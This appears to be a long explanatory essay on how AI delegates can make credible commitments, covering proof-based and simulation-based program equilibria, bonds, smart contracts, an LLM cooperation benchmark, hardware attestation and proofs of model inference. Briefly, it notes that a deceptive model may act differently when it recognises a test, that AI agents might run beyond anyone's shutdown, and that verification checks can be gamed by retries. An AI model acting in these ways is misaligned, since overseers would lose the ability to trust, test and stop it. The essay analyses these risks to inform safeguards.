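1. The second FairBot cooperates if there is a proof of A, since that is what it searches for. So □A → B. For the same reason, □B → A. The system can prove both from the programs' code.
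2. Anyone who has a proof of "A and B" can get a proof of A and a proof of B from it. So □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
3. Together, these give □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, the system proves "A and B".
5. The proof therefore exists. Both searches find it, and both programs cooperate.

FairBot has a rule to cooperate if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, but no rule to act on a proof of defection. This distinguishes mutual cooperation from mutual defection, which seems just as consistent at first because if both searches failed, both programs would defect, and there would be no cooperation to prove.

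The proof of Löb's theorem explains how the programs avoid an endless chain of "I will if you will". It uses a sentence that refers to itself, roughly "if the programs can verify this sentence, they will cooperate". If the programs verify it, they can also verify that they have done so, and from these two facts they can derive that they will cooperate. FairBots cooperate once they have derived this, so the sentence is true. The programs can find this reasoning, which is itself a proof of the sentence.

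Barasz and colleagues' FairBots look through infinitely many possible proofs, which no real computer can do. Critch limits the search to proofs of at most k characters and proves a version of Löb's theorem for this case. Write □ₖp for "p has a proof of at most k characters", let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f be a function that grows quickly enough. Then:

if ⊢ for all k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k), there is a threshold K such that ⊢ for all k > K, p(k).

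Let p(k) be the statement that two FairBots with search limit k cooperate with each other, and let f(k) = k. When k is above the threshold, a short enough proof exists and both cooperate. When k is too small to complete any proof, both defect. Critch extends the result to any two programs that cooperate whenever there is a short enough proof that the other cooperates. The programs can differ in text and programming language, so an extra comment no longer matters.

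The mathematics looks solid. Duclaux and colleagues have since checked the result for one proof system with Lean, software that verifies each step of a proof. They also proved a weaker form of one of Critch's assumptions, which is enough for the result to hold.

A simple search through all strings for a proof takes time that grows exponentially with the proof's length, and Duclaux and colleagues call a complete search impractical. Critch, Dennis and Russell reply that the order of the search doesn't affect the result, so the programs could try the right proof first and finish in a fraction of a second. Principals who wanted to cooperate could presumably supply that proof. A larger obstacle is that today's most capable delegates are large neural networks. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note that proving anything about what such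 a network will output may be difficult or impossible.

FairBot also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, earning 2 when it could earn 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a serious flaw. Before their PrudentBot cooperates, it must also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself but defects against unconditional cooperators, so a delegate that always cooperates can be exploited when others can read its code.

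Duclaux and colleagues show that a version of PrudentBot with limited search exists. Whether it still cooperates with its own copy depends on how long a proof must be to show that another search has failed, which is an unsolved problem.

### Programs that surprise their designers

Critch, Dennis and Russell analyze several other programs of this kind, and the results are often the opposite of what the designs suggest. One of them, CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), cooperates unless it finds a proof that its partner will defect. Two copies with large search limits defect against each other, even though CUPOD looks friendlier than FairBot and never exploits anyone. The argument is the same as for FairBot, with the actions exchanged. A proof that both defect would make both defect, so by the bounded version of Löb's theorem such a proof exists. Critch, Dennis and Russell suggest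 that organizations about to open their inner workings to each other should first replace policies like CUPOD's with policies like FairBot's.

They conjectured that FairBot would defect against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperated, but they could not prove it. Although CUPOD looks like FairBot with the two actions swapped, they saw that the proof checker might not treat the actions symmetrically. Duclaux and colleagues settled the question for a proof system they designed to be symmetric, in which swapping the two actions throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. Two mirror-image programs must therefore play opposite actions against each other. Since no program can exploit FairBot, FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates.

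Another of their programs, DIMCID, defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program will defect". Critch, Dennis and Russell set its play against an unconditional cooperator as an exercise, marked it "easy", and gave mutual cooperation as the answer. According to Duclaux and colleagues, that answer is wrong, and DIMCID defects against every program when its search limit is large enough. In formal logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore also prove the conditional and cause DIMCID to defect, which makes defection self-fulfilling whatever the other program does.

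Three specialists wrote a program of a few lines and misjudged what it would do against the simplest possible partner. Duclaux and colleagues considered 78 pairings among twelve such programs, and in nine of them the outcome still depends on unsolved questions about proof length. These results suggest that principals can see a delegate's code without knowing what it will do, which gives them a reason to choose a few well-studied programs over clever new ones.

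### Cooperation by simulation

Instead of proving things about the other program, a program can simulate it. But if each program always begins by simulating the other, the simulations never end. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that avoids this by cooperating immediately with a small probability e. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the simulated move.

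When two such programs meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first again, and so on. The chain stops with probability e at each step, so it stops eventually. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier one copies the move of the program it simulated, so both players always cooperate and get 2 each.

A program that always defects gets 3 if the simulating program cooperates without looking and 1 if it looks first, for an average of

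3e + 1(1 − e) = 1 + 2e.

When e is at most 1/2, a program that always defects against the simulating program gets 1 + 2e on average, which is no more than the 2 it would get by always cooperating. A program that cooperates at random with probability q gets 1 + 2e + (1 − 2e)q on average, which is also at most 2. Two copies of the simulating program are therefore in equilibrium.

At e = 0.05, the defector earns 1.10 instead of the 2 it would have earned by cooperating. A smaller e takes more computing time because the average chain contains 1/e programs, counting the first. That is 20 programs at e = 0.05 and 100 at e = 0.01.

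Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer explain that the simulations work like rounds of an imaginary repeated game. The chance of a further simulation, 1 − e, corresponds to δ, the chance of a further round. The condition e ≤ 1/2 is therefore the same as δ ≥ 1/2, the condition for cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with these payoffs.

The simulating program can work with any partner it can run, including a neural network, because it doesn't have to interpret the partner's code. It also treats programs with the same behavior alike. But unlike FairBot, it can be exploited, because it cooperates with a defector with probability e. A 5% chance of losing a small payment is tolerable, but hardly anyone would accept a 5% chance of disarming in front of an attacker.

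A large payoff for defecting against a cooperator causes a further problem. Suppose it is 101 instead of 3. The simulating program cooperates at least half the time against a program that tosses a fair coin. Since the tosses in the simulation and the real game are independent, the coin-tosser defects against a cooperator in at least a quarter of games. It earns 26 or more on average, far above the 2 from mutual cooperation, and no choice of e prevents this. The exact-copy program and FairBot avoid this problem because they always defect against the coin-tosser.

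### Three or more players

Oesterheld's program works for two players. With three, each program would have to simulate both of the others, and each simulation would start an average of 2 − 2e more. At e = 0.05 that is 1.9, so the number of simulations nearly doubles at each step and may never stop growing.

A program could instead simulate one other player chosen at random. Cooper and colleagues describe a game in which this fails. Players 2 and 3 can each either give everyone 3, including themselves, or keep 8. Player 1 can leave things as they are, or take 3 from one of the other two and give it to the other. If everyone cooperates, each gets 6. If player 2 defects alone, it gets 11. Punishment by player 1 alone would lower this to 8, which is still more than 6. If player 3 also defects in response, player 2 gets only 5, so deterring player 2 requires both punishments.

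Player 1 therefore has to punish the right player. If its program simulates only player 2, and player 2 defects in the simulation, player 1 can't tell whether that defection was unprovoked or a response to a defection by player 3.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below e, and treats the count as the number of earlier rounds. If the count is zero, it makes its opening move. Otherwise it simulates every player in each earlier round by feeding them shortened versions of the sequence. Each simulation has fewer earlier rounds than the program that started it, so the process stops. The program also gets a full history, so it can identify who defected first.

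With this shared sequence, these programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than their threat point. That is almost the full range allowed by Tennenholtz's theorem, and the programs' texts don't have to be identical. The shared sequence also deals with the coin-tosser, because the programs can detect and punish a player whose simulated program uses private random numbers.

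Without shared random numbers, simulation achieves less. Cooper and colleagues show that it can still support cooperation in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects from each player's action, as in their example. But they prove that no simulation-based program of the general kind they consider can reach every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem, and it is unknown exactly which outcomes are possible. So for delegates of thousands of people, it matters whether there is a source of randomness that everyone accepts.

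All these models also assume that the players know each other's payoffs. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* extends the approach to players with private information. Their programs can condition both disclosure and cooperation on what the other programs would do.

### True code, faithful execution and no later change

The theorems require that the code each program reads is the code the other player will run. Critch, Dennis and Russell explicitly assume that each side has full visibility of the other's "true operating procedures". If the builder can show the exact-copy program but run one that always defects, the builder gets 3 and the surveyor gets 0. Partial knowledge can be enough for cooperation, but Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always substitute a program that looks the same to the other but acts differently, the only equilibrium outcomes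 are those of the base game.

The output of each program also has to become the player's action. Tennenholtz notes that the computer that runs the programs need not have the authority to carry out their decisions. His theorem assumes that those decisions are carried out. In the sale of the maps, the builder's program might output "pay" while the builder closes the bank account. A delegate that controls the money could prevent this, unlike one that only recommends a payment.

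Finally, nobody may change a program after the other side has read it. Suppose the delegates read each other's code at noon and act at one o'clock, and the builder can replace its program in between. The surveyor's program is already set to cooperate, so the builder switches to a program that defects and gets 3. If the surveyor expects this, it won't cooperate in the first place. The gap between inspection and action creates the same danger that Hobbes saw in the gap between one party's performance and the other's.

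Tennenholtz's setup largely avoids the first and third problems because both players submit their programs to one shared computer, which lets each program read the other and then runs them. But the players have to trust whoever operates that computer to run the programs they submitted.

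## The case for escrow and self-executing contracts

Nobody needs to read a delegate's code if the delegate has already handed over something it will lose by cheating. Long before computers, rulers sent sons to live at a rival's court as security for a treaty, and a tenant's deposit works the same way. If a smart contract holds the deposit, neither party has to trust the other, or a judge, to return it.

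### Hostages and bonds

In *Credible Commitments*, the economist Oliver Williamson (1983) uses the idea of hostages to explain ordinary business practices. A manufacturer may hesitate to buy specialized equipment for one customer's orders, because the equipment is worth little to anyone else if the customer cancels. The customer can overcome this hesitation by pledging a hostage, something it loses if it cancels. Two firms can also make themselves vulnerable to each other. Williamson offers a similar interpretation of why rival oil companies supplied each other with fuel in different regions.

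A good hostage is worth more to the giver than to the holder, because a holder who would profit by keeping it has a reason to invent a breach. Some smart contracts therefore destroy a forfeited bond instead of paying it to the other party. But a destroyed bond can't compensate the injured party, which is one of the uses that the survey *Commitments by Hostage Posting* considers. The survey also considers signaling. A party that intends to keep its word expects to get its bond back, so its willingness to post one is some evidence of that intention.

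How large does the bond have to be? Suppose that a party gains g by cheating, that the other side detects the cheating with probability q, and that the cheater then forfeits a bond B. Cheating doesn't pay on average if

g − qB ≤ 0, which means B ≥ g/q.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, the gain from defecting, g, is 1 whatever the other player does. If detection is certain, a bond of 1 is enough. If the chance of detection is 25%, the bond must be at least 4, twice what each player earns from mutual cooperation. At 1%, it must be at least 100.

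Mistaken accusations raise the required bond. If an honest party also loses its bond with probability f, its average loss is fB, and the condition becomes B ≥ g/(q − f). With q at 25% and f at 5%, the minimum bond rises from 4 to 5, and honest parties lose an average of 0.25 per deal. If the judge punishes honest parties as often as cheats, no bond is large enough to deter cheating.

### The cost of locked capital

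A bond has a cost even when everyone is honest, because its owner can't use the money for anything else. Suppose a delegate has 1,000 deals open at once and could gain $10 by cheating in any of them. If cheating is detected 25% of the time, the delegate needs a $40 bond for each deal, or $40,000 in total. If capital costs 5% a year, tying up that money costs $2,000 a year. Bonds suit short deals better than long ones, because each bond costs about half a cent if the deal lasts a day but $2, a fifth of the gain from cheating, if it lasts a year.

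Pooling the deals under one shared bond would help. The delegate would forfeit the bond if a single breach were detected. If breaches are detected independently across deals, a delegate that cheats in all 1,000 is almost certain to lose the bond, so about $10,000 is enough. The delegate's partners would have to accept a common contract and a common judge of breaches.

Bonds also exclude honest people who have no capital, which is a problem for anyone who wants every person to have a delegate. No bond can deter a party if g/q exceeds the value of everything that party owns.

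### Contracts in machines

In the 1990s, the computer scientist Nick Szabo proposed building such pledges into machines. Szabo (1996), in *Smart Contracts*, notes that people have traditionally regarded contract enforcement as a basic job of government. He thought software and hardware could make many kinds of breach expensive without waiting for a court to act. He called the vending machine a primitive ancestor of the smart contract. Anyone with coins can trade with it, and its lockbox protects the owner as long as breaking in costs more than the money inside.

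Szabo's more ambitious example is a car bought on credit that starts only for someone who holds the right cryptographic key. If the buyer misses payments, control of the key passes to the bank, and when the buyer makes the last payment, the bank's access ends permanently. Szabo saw that a crude version would be dangerous, since the software might disable a car at full speed on a highway. Someone has to anticipate each such exception and write it into the program, whereas a court can deal with it afterward.

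When Szabo wrote this, somebody still had to run the computer that held the assets. He observed that accountants had long divided tasks among employees so that no single person could commit fraud, and thought digital systems should do the same. Blockchains apply much the same principle by dividing the job of running the computer among many participants.

### A swap between two blockchains

An atomic swap is a self-executing contract that lets two parties trade coins on different blockchains without outside help. "Atomic" means either both transfers happen or neither does. A forum user, TierNolan, described the idea in 2013.

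The design uses a hash function, the kind of calculation that produces the fingerprints linking a blockchain's blocks. Computing a number's fingerprint is easy, but finding a number that produces a given fingerprint is practically impossible. Suppose Ada's delegate has a coin on the first blockchain, Ben's delegate has one on the second, and they want to trade.

1. Ada's delegate picks a long random number, the secret, and computes its fingerprint.
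2. It locks Ada's coin in a contract on the first blockchain. The contract pays Ben if he supplies the number that matches the fingerprint within 48 hours. Otherwise Ada can take the coin back.
3. Ben's delegate copies the fingerprint and locks Ben's coin on the second blockchain. This contract pays Ada if she supplies the same number within 24 hours. Otherwise Ben can take his coin back.
4. Ada's delegate claims Ben's coin, and to do so it has to publish the secret on the second blockchain.
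5. Ben's delegate reads the secret there and uses it to claim Ada's coin on the first.

If Ben's delegate never locks his coin, Ada gets hers back after 48 hours. If Ada's delegate never publishes the secret, both get their coins back. The time limit on Ada's coin has to be longer than the one on Ben's. If both were 24 hours, Ada's delegate could claim Ben's coin in the last minute and leave Ben's delegate no time to claim Ada's. With the longer limit, Ben's delegate has about a day to do so.

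Neither blockchain has to verify what happened on the other. Each contract checks only whether a number matches a fingerprint and whether time has run out, and the validators of its own blockchain can check both. Ben's delegate carries the secret from one contract to the other and has a strong incentive to do so. The swap therefore needs no oracle. It also needs no bond, because only the coins themselves are at stake.

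Ada can still end up with both coins if Ben's delegate goes offline for that last day. Her delegate can also wait almost 24 hours and complete the trade only if prices have moved in her favor, which gives her a free option at Ben's expense. Shorter time limits reduce the option's value but leave less time to recover from a fault or a congested network.

### A sale with two deposits

Most trade involves something that isn't on a blockchain. The documentation for Solidity, the main programming language for smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, includes an example contract for such sales, in which the buyer and seller both post deposits. For the surveyor's maps, priced at $100, it works as follows.

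1. The surveyor's delegate locks $200 in the contract.
2. The builder's delegate also locks $200, which is the price plus a $100 deposit.
3. The surveyor's delegate sends the maps.
4. The builder's delegate confirms that they have arrived. The contract returns $100 to the builder and pays the surveyor $300, which is its own deposit plus the price.

Without a confirmation, all $400 stays locked indefinitely, and no outsider has to decide who is right. The builder therefore gains nothing by taking the maps and not confirming receipt, and the surveyor seems to lose $200 by sending nothing.

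But the deposits protect the builder only if the seller believes that the builder's delegate would give up $100 to punish it. Refusing to confirm costs the builder $100 whether the maps are excellent, worthless or missing, so a delegate that cares only about money will always confirm. A seller that foresees this can send an empty file and collect $300. People often give up money to punish a cheat because they are angry. A delegate might do so if the seller could read its code and see that it confirms only good maps, but a delegate that can bind itself this way could also threaten not to confirm unless the seller gives a discount.

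The contract can sometimes check the delivery itself, if both sides know the fingerprint of the right file in advance. The program compares that fingerprint with the fingerprint of the file the seller delivers. A match proves that the file is the promised one, but an oracle still has to judge whether the maps are accurate and decide who gets the deposits. The bond condition then applies to the seller, with q as the chance that the oracle catches bad maps and f as the chance that it rejects good ones.

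### When the oracle is wrong

A dispute on Polymarket in March 2025 showed what a bad report can do. Polymarket is a prediction market, where people buy shares that pay out if a stated event happens. Smart contracts hold the money and, for many questions, rely on an oracle called UMA. Anyone can propose an answer by posting a bond, and anyone can post a bond to dispute it. If the dispute continues, holders of UMA's tokens vote, with one vote per token.

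Traders bet about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. The two governments didn't sign one until April 30, but UMA's voters answered yes, and the contracts paid the people who had bet on yes. Traders accused one large holder of casting about a quarter of the votes through several accounts. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its guidance on the question but refused refunds, saying the market had not malfunctioned.

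In a narrow sense that was true, because the software did exactly what its code required, but people who had bet correctly lost their money. Whether the voters were dishonest or just mistaken is disputed, but the contracts would have paid out the same way in either case.

The bond condition also applies to the people who run an oracle. They must stand to lose more from a false report than they could gain from it, and the possible gain grows with the total value of the contracts that depend on the answer. If thousands of contracts relied on the same AI judge, finding an input that makes it rule incorrectly would be worth a great deal.

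### Why decentralized devices might suit AI agents

Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) argue in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that AI agents particularly need commitments that don't depend on one trusted party. Several of these researchers work for organizations that build or invest in blockchain systems, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but they are frank about the problems with such commitments.

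Sun and colleagues claim that policy and regulation are too slow and too weak to coordinate a mixture of people and algorithms, especially when the participants have never met. Research on cooperation between AI agents often avoids this problem by assuming a mediator, an outside party that players can allow to act for them and that always does what it has announced. Sun and colleagues doubt that a real mediator would be so reliable. If agents ask a mediator to vouch for them because they don't want to publish their internal parameters, one agent can bribe the mediator to lie, and the others can't prove it. The mediator's concern for its reputation may not prevent this. They point to the antitrust litigation over Google's advertising auctions, where Google ran the whole market and had a great deal of reputation at stake.

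Identity checks don't solve the problem either, because a program can return under another name. People already use smart contracts where cheating could earn millions to billions of dollars. Few proposals in cooperative AI have faced attackers with so much to gain. But the programs in these markets mostly follow narrow trading strategies, and are very different from a delegate that negotiates about asthma or building work.

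Decentralization has not removed the self-interested mediator either. On a blockchain, an operator still orders the transactions in each block and can see them before they take effect. If a delegate is about to make a purchase large enough to raise the price, the operator can buy first and sell to the delegate at the higher price. The profit available from this kind of manipulation is called maximal extractable value.

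Sun and colleagues list further problems. Agents can feed false information into a contract that works perfectly. In earlier experiments, one agent learned to propose contracts that gave it nearly all the gains from cooperation. They also warn that monitoring and penalties fail when a few opportunities to cheat are vastly more profitable than the rest. A bond that covers the usual g will be far too small when g is a thousand times larger, and they cite an exploit of this sort that cost $20 million.

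### Four mechanisms and six language models

Sun and colleagues called for experiments on how well AI agents cooperate when they can make commitments. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared four mechanisms for sustaining cooperation, although their agents played for points, not money. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning, which they count as two models. They told each model to maximize its own points and gave the actions neutral labels so that the models would not recognize a famous game. They ran every possible match-up three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions.

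The four games were:

- **Prisoner's Dilemma**, with the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0.
- **Public Goods.** Each of three players keeps 1 point or puts it in a common pot. The pot grows by half and all three share it equally, so each gets 1.5 if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does.
- **Traveler's Dilemma.** Two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both earn that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns 2 more than the lower price and the other earns 2 less than it. Undercutting pays at every step down, until both charge 2.
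- **Trust Game.** One player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. Both get 10 if they cooperate and 4 if neither does, but a partner who keeps the returns on a full investment gets 20 and leaves the investor with nothing.

Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, partners changed every round, and players saw a record of their new partner's recent games. A fuller version of the record also included games played by that partner's earlier partners.

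Players could let a mediator choose for them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a good mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. If the other player delegates, delegating yields 2, defecting independently yields 1, and cooperating independently yields 0. The exact-copy program works similarly, but relies on matching texts instead of a mediator.

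A contract specified payments between the players for each action. For example, if anyone who defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma has to pay the other player 2, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 2, whatever the other player does. The contract took effect only if every player signed it, which matters because economists have shown that one-sided promises of payment don't produce cooperation in this game. The models designed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which proposal to use.

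Tewolde and colleagues prove that all of these mechanisms can support full cooperation in equilibrium, provided that, for repetition and reputation, the chance of further rounds is high enough. Everyone defecting also remains an equilibrium. The models' results differed widely. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 the payoff when everyone cooperates, so the numbers measure gains from cooperation, not how often the models cooperated. The single-game figures are rescaled from the average payoffs Tewolde and colleagues report.

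| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public Goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | Average | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Repetition | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 59 | 99 |
| Reputation, short record | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32 | – |
| Reputation, full record | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 23 | – |
| Mediation | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 70 | 100 |
| Contracts | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80 | 100 |

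Without a mechanism, the newer models defected almost every time, with or without reasoning. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Contracts did best on average, and by a wide margin in Public Goods, where a player deals with two others at once, but repetition did slightly better in the Trust Game.

The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that score best. Without a mechanism, this switching eliminates the remaining cooperators. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it eliminates the models that handle the mechanism badly, and the rest cooperate almost completely. Tewolde and colleagues could not run this simulation for reputation, where partners keep changing.

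Surprisingly, more information about reputation made the results worse. Models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record. An earlier experiment suggested the opposite pattern in people, who gave more when reciprocity was indirect. If delegates resemble these models, those that deal mostly with strangers may need contracts more than the Maghribi traders did.

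The models were fairly good at designing contracts. In 94% of the contracts proposed in Public Goods and 81% in the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation was at least as good as any other action, whatever the other players did. Weaker models had more trouble with mediators, and GPT-4o sometimes chose at random to "stay unpredictable" even after working out that delegating was its best choice. These difficulties explain most of the gap between mediation and contracts, a gap that disappears after selection.

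The average gains were not shared equally among the models. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning scored 114 across the four games, more than full cooperation would have given it, while Claude scored 56. In Public Goods, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point that everyone gets when nobody contributes. The margins of error are large, and Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice". Still, these results fit the warning from Sun and colleagues that one party may write the contract to take most of the surplus. A principal with a weaker delegate could end up worse off under an enforceable contract than with no contract.

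The experiment also assumes perfect enforcement. Once players sign a contract, the experimenters' software tracks every action and transfers the points, and a mediator always plays as announced. Nobody has to lock up capital, rely on an oracle or worry about who runs the software. Repetition and reputation work without this enforcement, so the score of 59 for repetition is better evidence about a world without an enforcer than the score of 80 for contracts.

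If detection is weak, a contract may no longer prevent defection. Suppose the system detects only a quarter of defections under the contract that makes a defector pay 2. The expected payment falls to 0.5, less than the 1 a player gains by defecting, so defection is again the best choice whatever the other player does. To restore cooperation, the payment would have to be at least 4, and the players would have to deposit it before the game began.

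## The case for agents that prove how they will behave

A principal may have good reasons to keep its delegate's code secret. The code might reveal the highest price the delegate will pay, or contain a model that was expensive to train and that a rival could copy. Bonds don't require anyone to read code, but they deter cheating only if someone can detect it. A delegate could instead prove the few facts the other side cares about and hide everything else.

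### How attestation works

Attestation relies on an enclave, a sealed-off part of a chip. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Sovereign Agents*, explain that an enclave isolates a program from the machine's own operating system, so even the staff of a cloud service can't read or alter what runs inside. Intel, AMD and ARM have built enclaves into processors, and Nvidia has extended the idea to GPUs, the chips that run most AI models. If the surveyor's delegate wants evidence about the builder's, a typical exchange goes like this:

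1. The chip's maker puts a secret signing key inside each chip. It also issues a certificate, signed with the maker's own key, which states that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. The builder's computer loads the delegate's software into the enclave, and the hardware computes a fingerprint of it, the measurement. Changing a single character would change the measurement.
3. The surveyor's delegate sends a new random number, so that the builder can't reuse an old answer.
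4. The chip signs the measurement, the random number and a public key that the enclave has just generated.
5. The surveyor's delegate checks the certificate against the maker's published key and the signature against the certificate. It then compares the measurement with the fingerprint of the software it expected.
6. If everything matches, it encrypts its messages with the enclave's new public key. Only the measured software can read them, so the builder can't show one program and connect another.

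Anyone can compute the expected fingerprint of public code. If the code is secret, the surveyor could rely on an auditor who has read it, or the two sides could put the secret model inside a small public program. For example, the public program could run the builder's private model on the maps, output only yes or no, and erase the maps after a no. The builder could then judge the maps before paying, without the surveyor losing them if the sale fell through.

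A program that fetches its instructions from the internet after loading has the same hardware measurement whatever those instructions are. For an AI delegate, the attested software must therefore also check the fingerprints of the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), its standing instructions and its tools.

Attestation can support two of the assumptions behind code inspection: that a delegate runs the code it shows and that nobody changes it later. Hu and Rong describe AI agents on the platform Spore.fun that even the people who launched them can't unilaterally control or shut down. That makes an agent's commitments more believable, but it may also leave nobody able to stop an agent that causes harm. The parties still have to trust the chip's maker. As Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next*, attestation only moves trust to the maker's keys, its firmware and the chip's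 resistance to snooping.

### Proving a model's computation

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't need a trusted chip. The model's provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes all the weights without revealing them. With each reply, the provider supplies a proof that the committed model computes that reply from the prompt.

Checking such a proof can take much less work than running the model. Write the computation as n equations, and let eᵢ be the difference between the two sides of equation i. If the provider computed honestly, every eᵢ is 0. Instead of checking each equation, choose random numbers r₁ to rₙ between 0 and p − 1, where p is a large prime, and look at the remainder when p divides

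r₁e₁ + r₂e₂ + … + rₙeₙ.

If all the equations hold, the remainder is 0. If even one eᵢ is not a multiple of p, the remainder is 0 with probability only 1/p. The provider has to commit to every number in the computation before it learns the random numbers, so it can't choose false values that cancel out. Further random checks reduce the claim about the whole sum to claims about a few values, which the provider reveals. To make the proof zero-knowledge, the provider also hides those values behind random masks.

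An error of exactly p would look like no error. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a p of about 2.1 billion and proves that no quantity in the equations can grow large enough to cause this. It draws the random numbers from a much larger set than 0 to p − 1, so the estimated chance of error per round is about 2⁻¹⁰³.

The largest model whose computation has been fully proved so far appears to be Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for any one token (a word or fragment of a word). The AI company Anthropic and outside collaborators proved it with a research prototype, FlashProve, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). FlashProve can prove about 110 tokens per second on a single GPU, so 1,000 tokens would take about nine seconds. Another system, VerInf, took 14.3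 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model, according to Anthropic's report, as cited in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). Solberg's prover, Sable, handles smaller models but longer texts.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
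| Proof size | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check one proof | 17 to 21 seconds | 19 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| GPU time compared with running the model | About 70 to 95 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The two cost ratios use different baselines, so they don't show which system is more efficient. Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, which is already small for important messages. But Sable suits only models with public weights, because about 20,000 of its proofs would leak enough information to reconstruct secret weights.

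Both systems also prove a slightly different model from the one companies normally serve. Ordinary AI models use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. Proofs need exact integers. Solberg reports that FlashProve's integer model prefers a different next token from the original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts. If these mismatches were independent, a 100-token reply would match throughout about once in 1,100 tries. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies in Anthropic's own test matched at every position. An honest delegate could therefore fail the check unless it ran the integer version from the start. Solberg has built software that runs the integer version at close to normal speed for single requests, with some loss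 of accuracy.

Song's alternative is to leave the normal model alone and prove only random samples of its computation, within a tolerance for rounding. If a fraction σ of the work is bad and the proof covers k random pieces, it catches the cheat with probability

1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ.

When half the tokens in a reply are false (σ = ½), 105 samples miss the cheating with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even 2⁶⁴ attempts would give a cheat at most a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of escaping. This works well against a company that secretly swaps in a cheaper model, which spoils most of the work, but badly for agreements, where one word can be the breach. If one token in 1,000 is false, 105 samples find it only about 10% of the time, and a dishonest provider can keep retrying until the sample misses it. Song acknowledges that the default settings tolerate false tokens up to just under half of a reply.

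### What a proof of a reply leaves open

People often confuse three claims: that a certain model ran, that a certain reply came from it, and that it will keep an agreement in every future case. Attestation can establish that the model ran and, if the enclave signs the model's replies, that a reply came from it. A zero-knowledge proof links a reply to a model without the enclave. Song explains that, strictly, the proof shows that the provider holds a valid record of the computation, not which machine did the work. This distinction rarely matters to someone making a deal.

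Even the proof that a model produced a given reply has limits. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token. An optional setting covers the whole reply by a looser standard, but Solberg points out that a reply cut short still passes, so "We accept, unless the price rises" could become "We accept". Sable's proofs also cover the point at which the model stopped. Neither system prevents a principal from asking the model the same question in 50 ways and sending only the answer the principal likes.

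Suppose that on Monday the builder's delegate proves that a particular model wrote "We will pay on Friday". The builder could still switch to another model on Thursday. To prevent this, the two sides could put the money in a smart contract that carries out only instructions proven to come from the original model, or keep the only key to the money in an enclave with that model. The builder could not then replace the model without losing access to the money.

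But the original model might still fail to pay on Friday. It might misread the invoice, or the builder might have found wording that makes it refuse. The proof would then correctly show that the promised model had broken the promise.

Testing can help. If a model fulfills its commitments in all of 1,000 independent trials, a standard estimate puts its failure rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. That estimate holds only if future situations resemble the trials, and a principal who wants to escape a bargain will look for a situation that doesn't. A deceptive model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test.

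### Formal verification and its size limits

Formal verification is the only one of these methods that directly covers every future case. It proves mathematically that a program has some property for all inputs in a stated range, without running the program on each one.

Suppose a tiny network takes two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1. It computes h = max(0, 2x − y) and then offers a payment of 3 − h. Since 2x − y lies between −1 and 2, h lies between 0 and 2, and the payment is always between 1 and 3. This argument covers infinitely many inputs. In larger networks, ranges calculated this way become too wide because the calculation doesn't track how values depend on each other. For example, x − x is always 0, but using only the fact that each term lies between 0 and 1 gives a range of −1 to 1.

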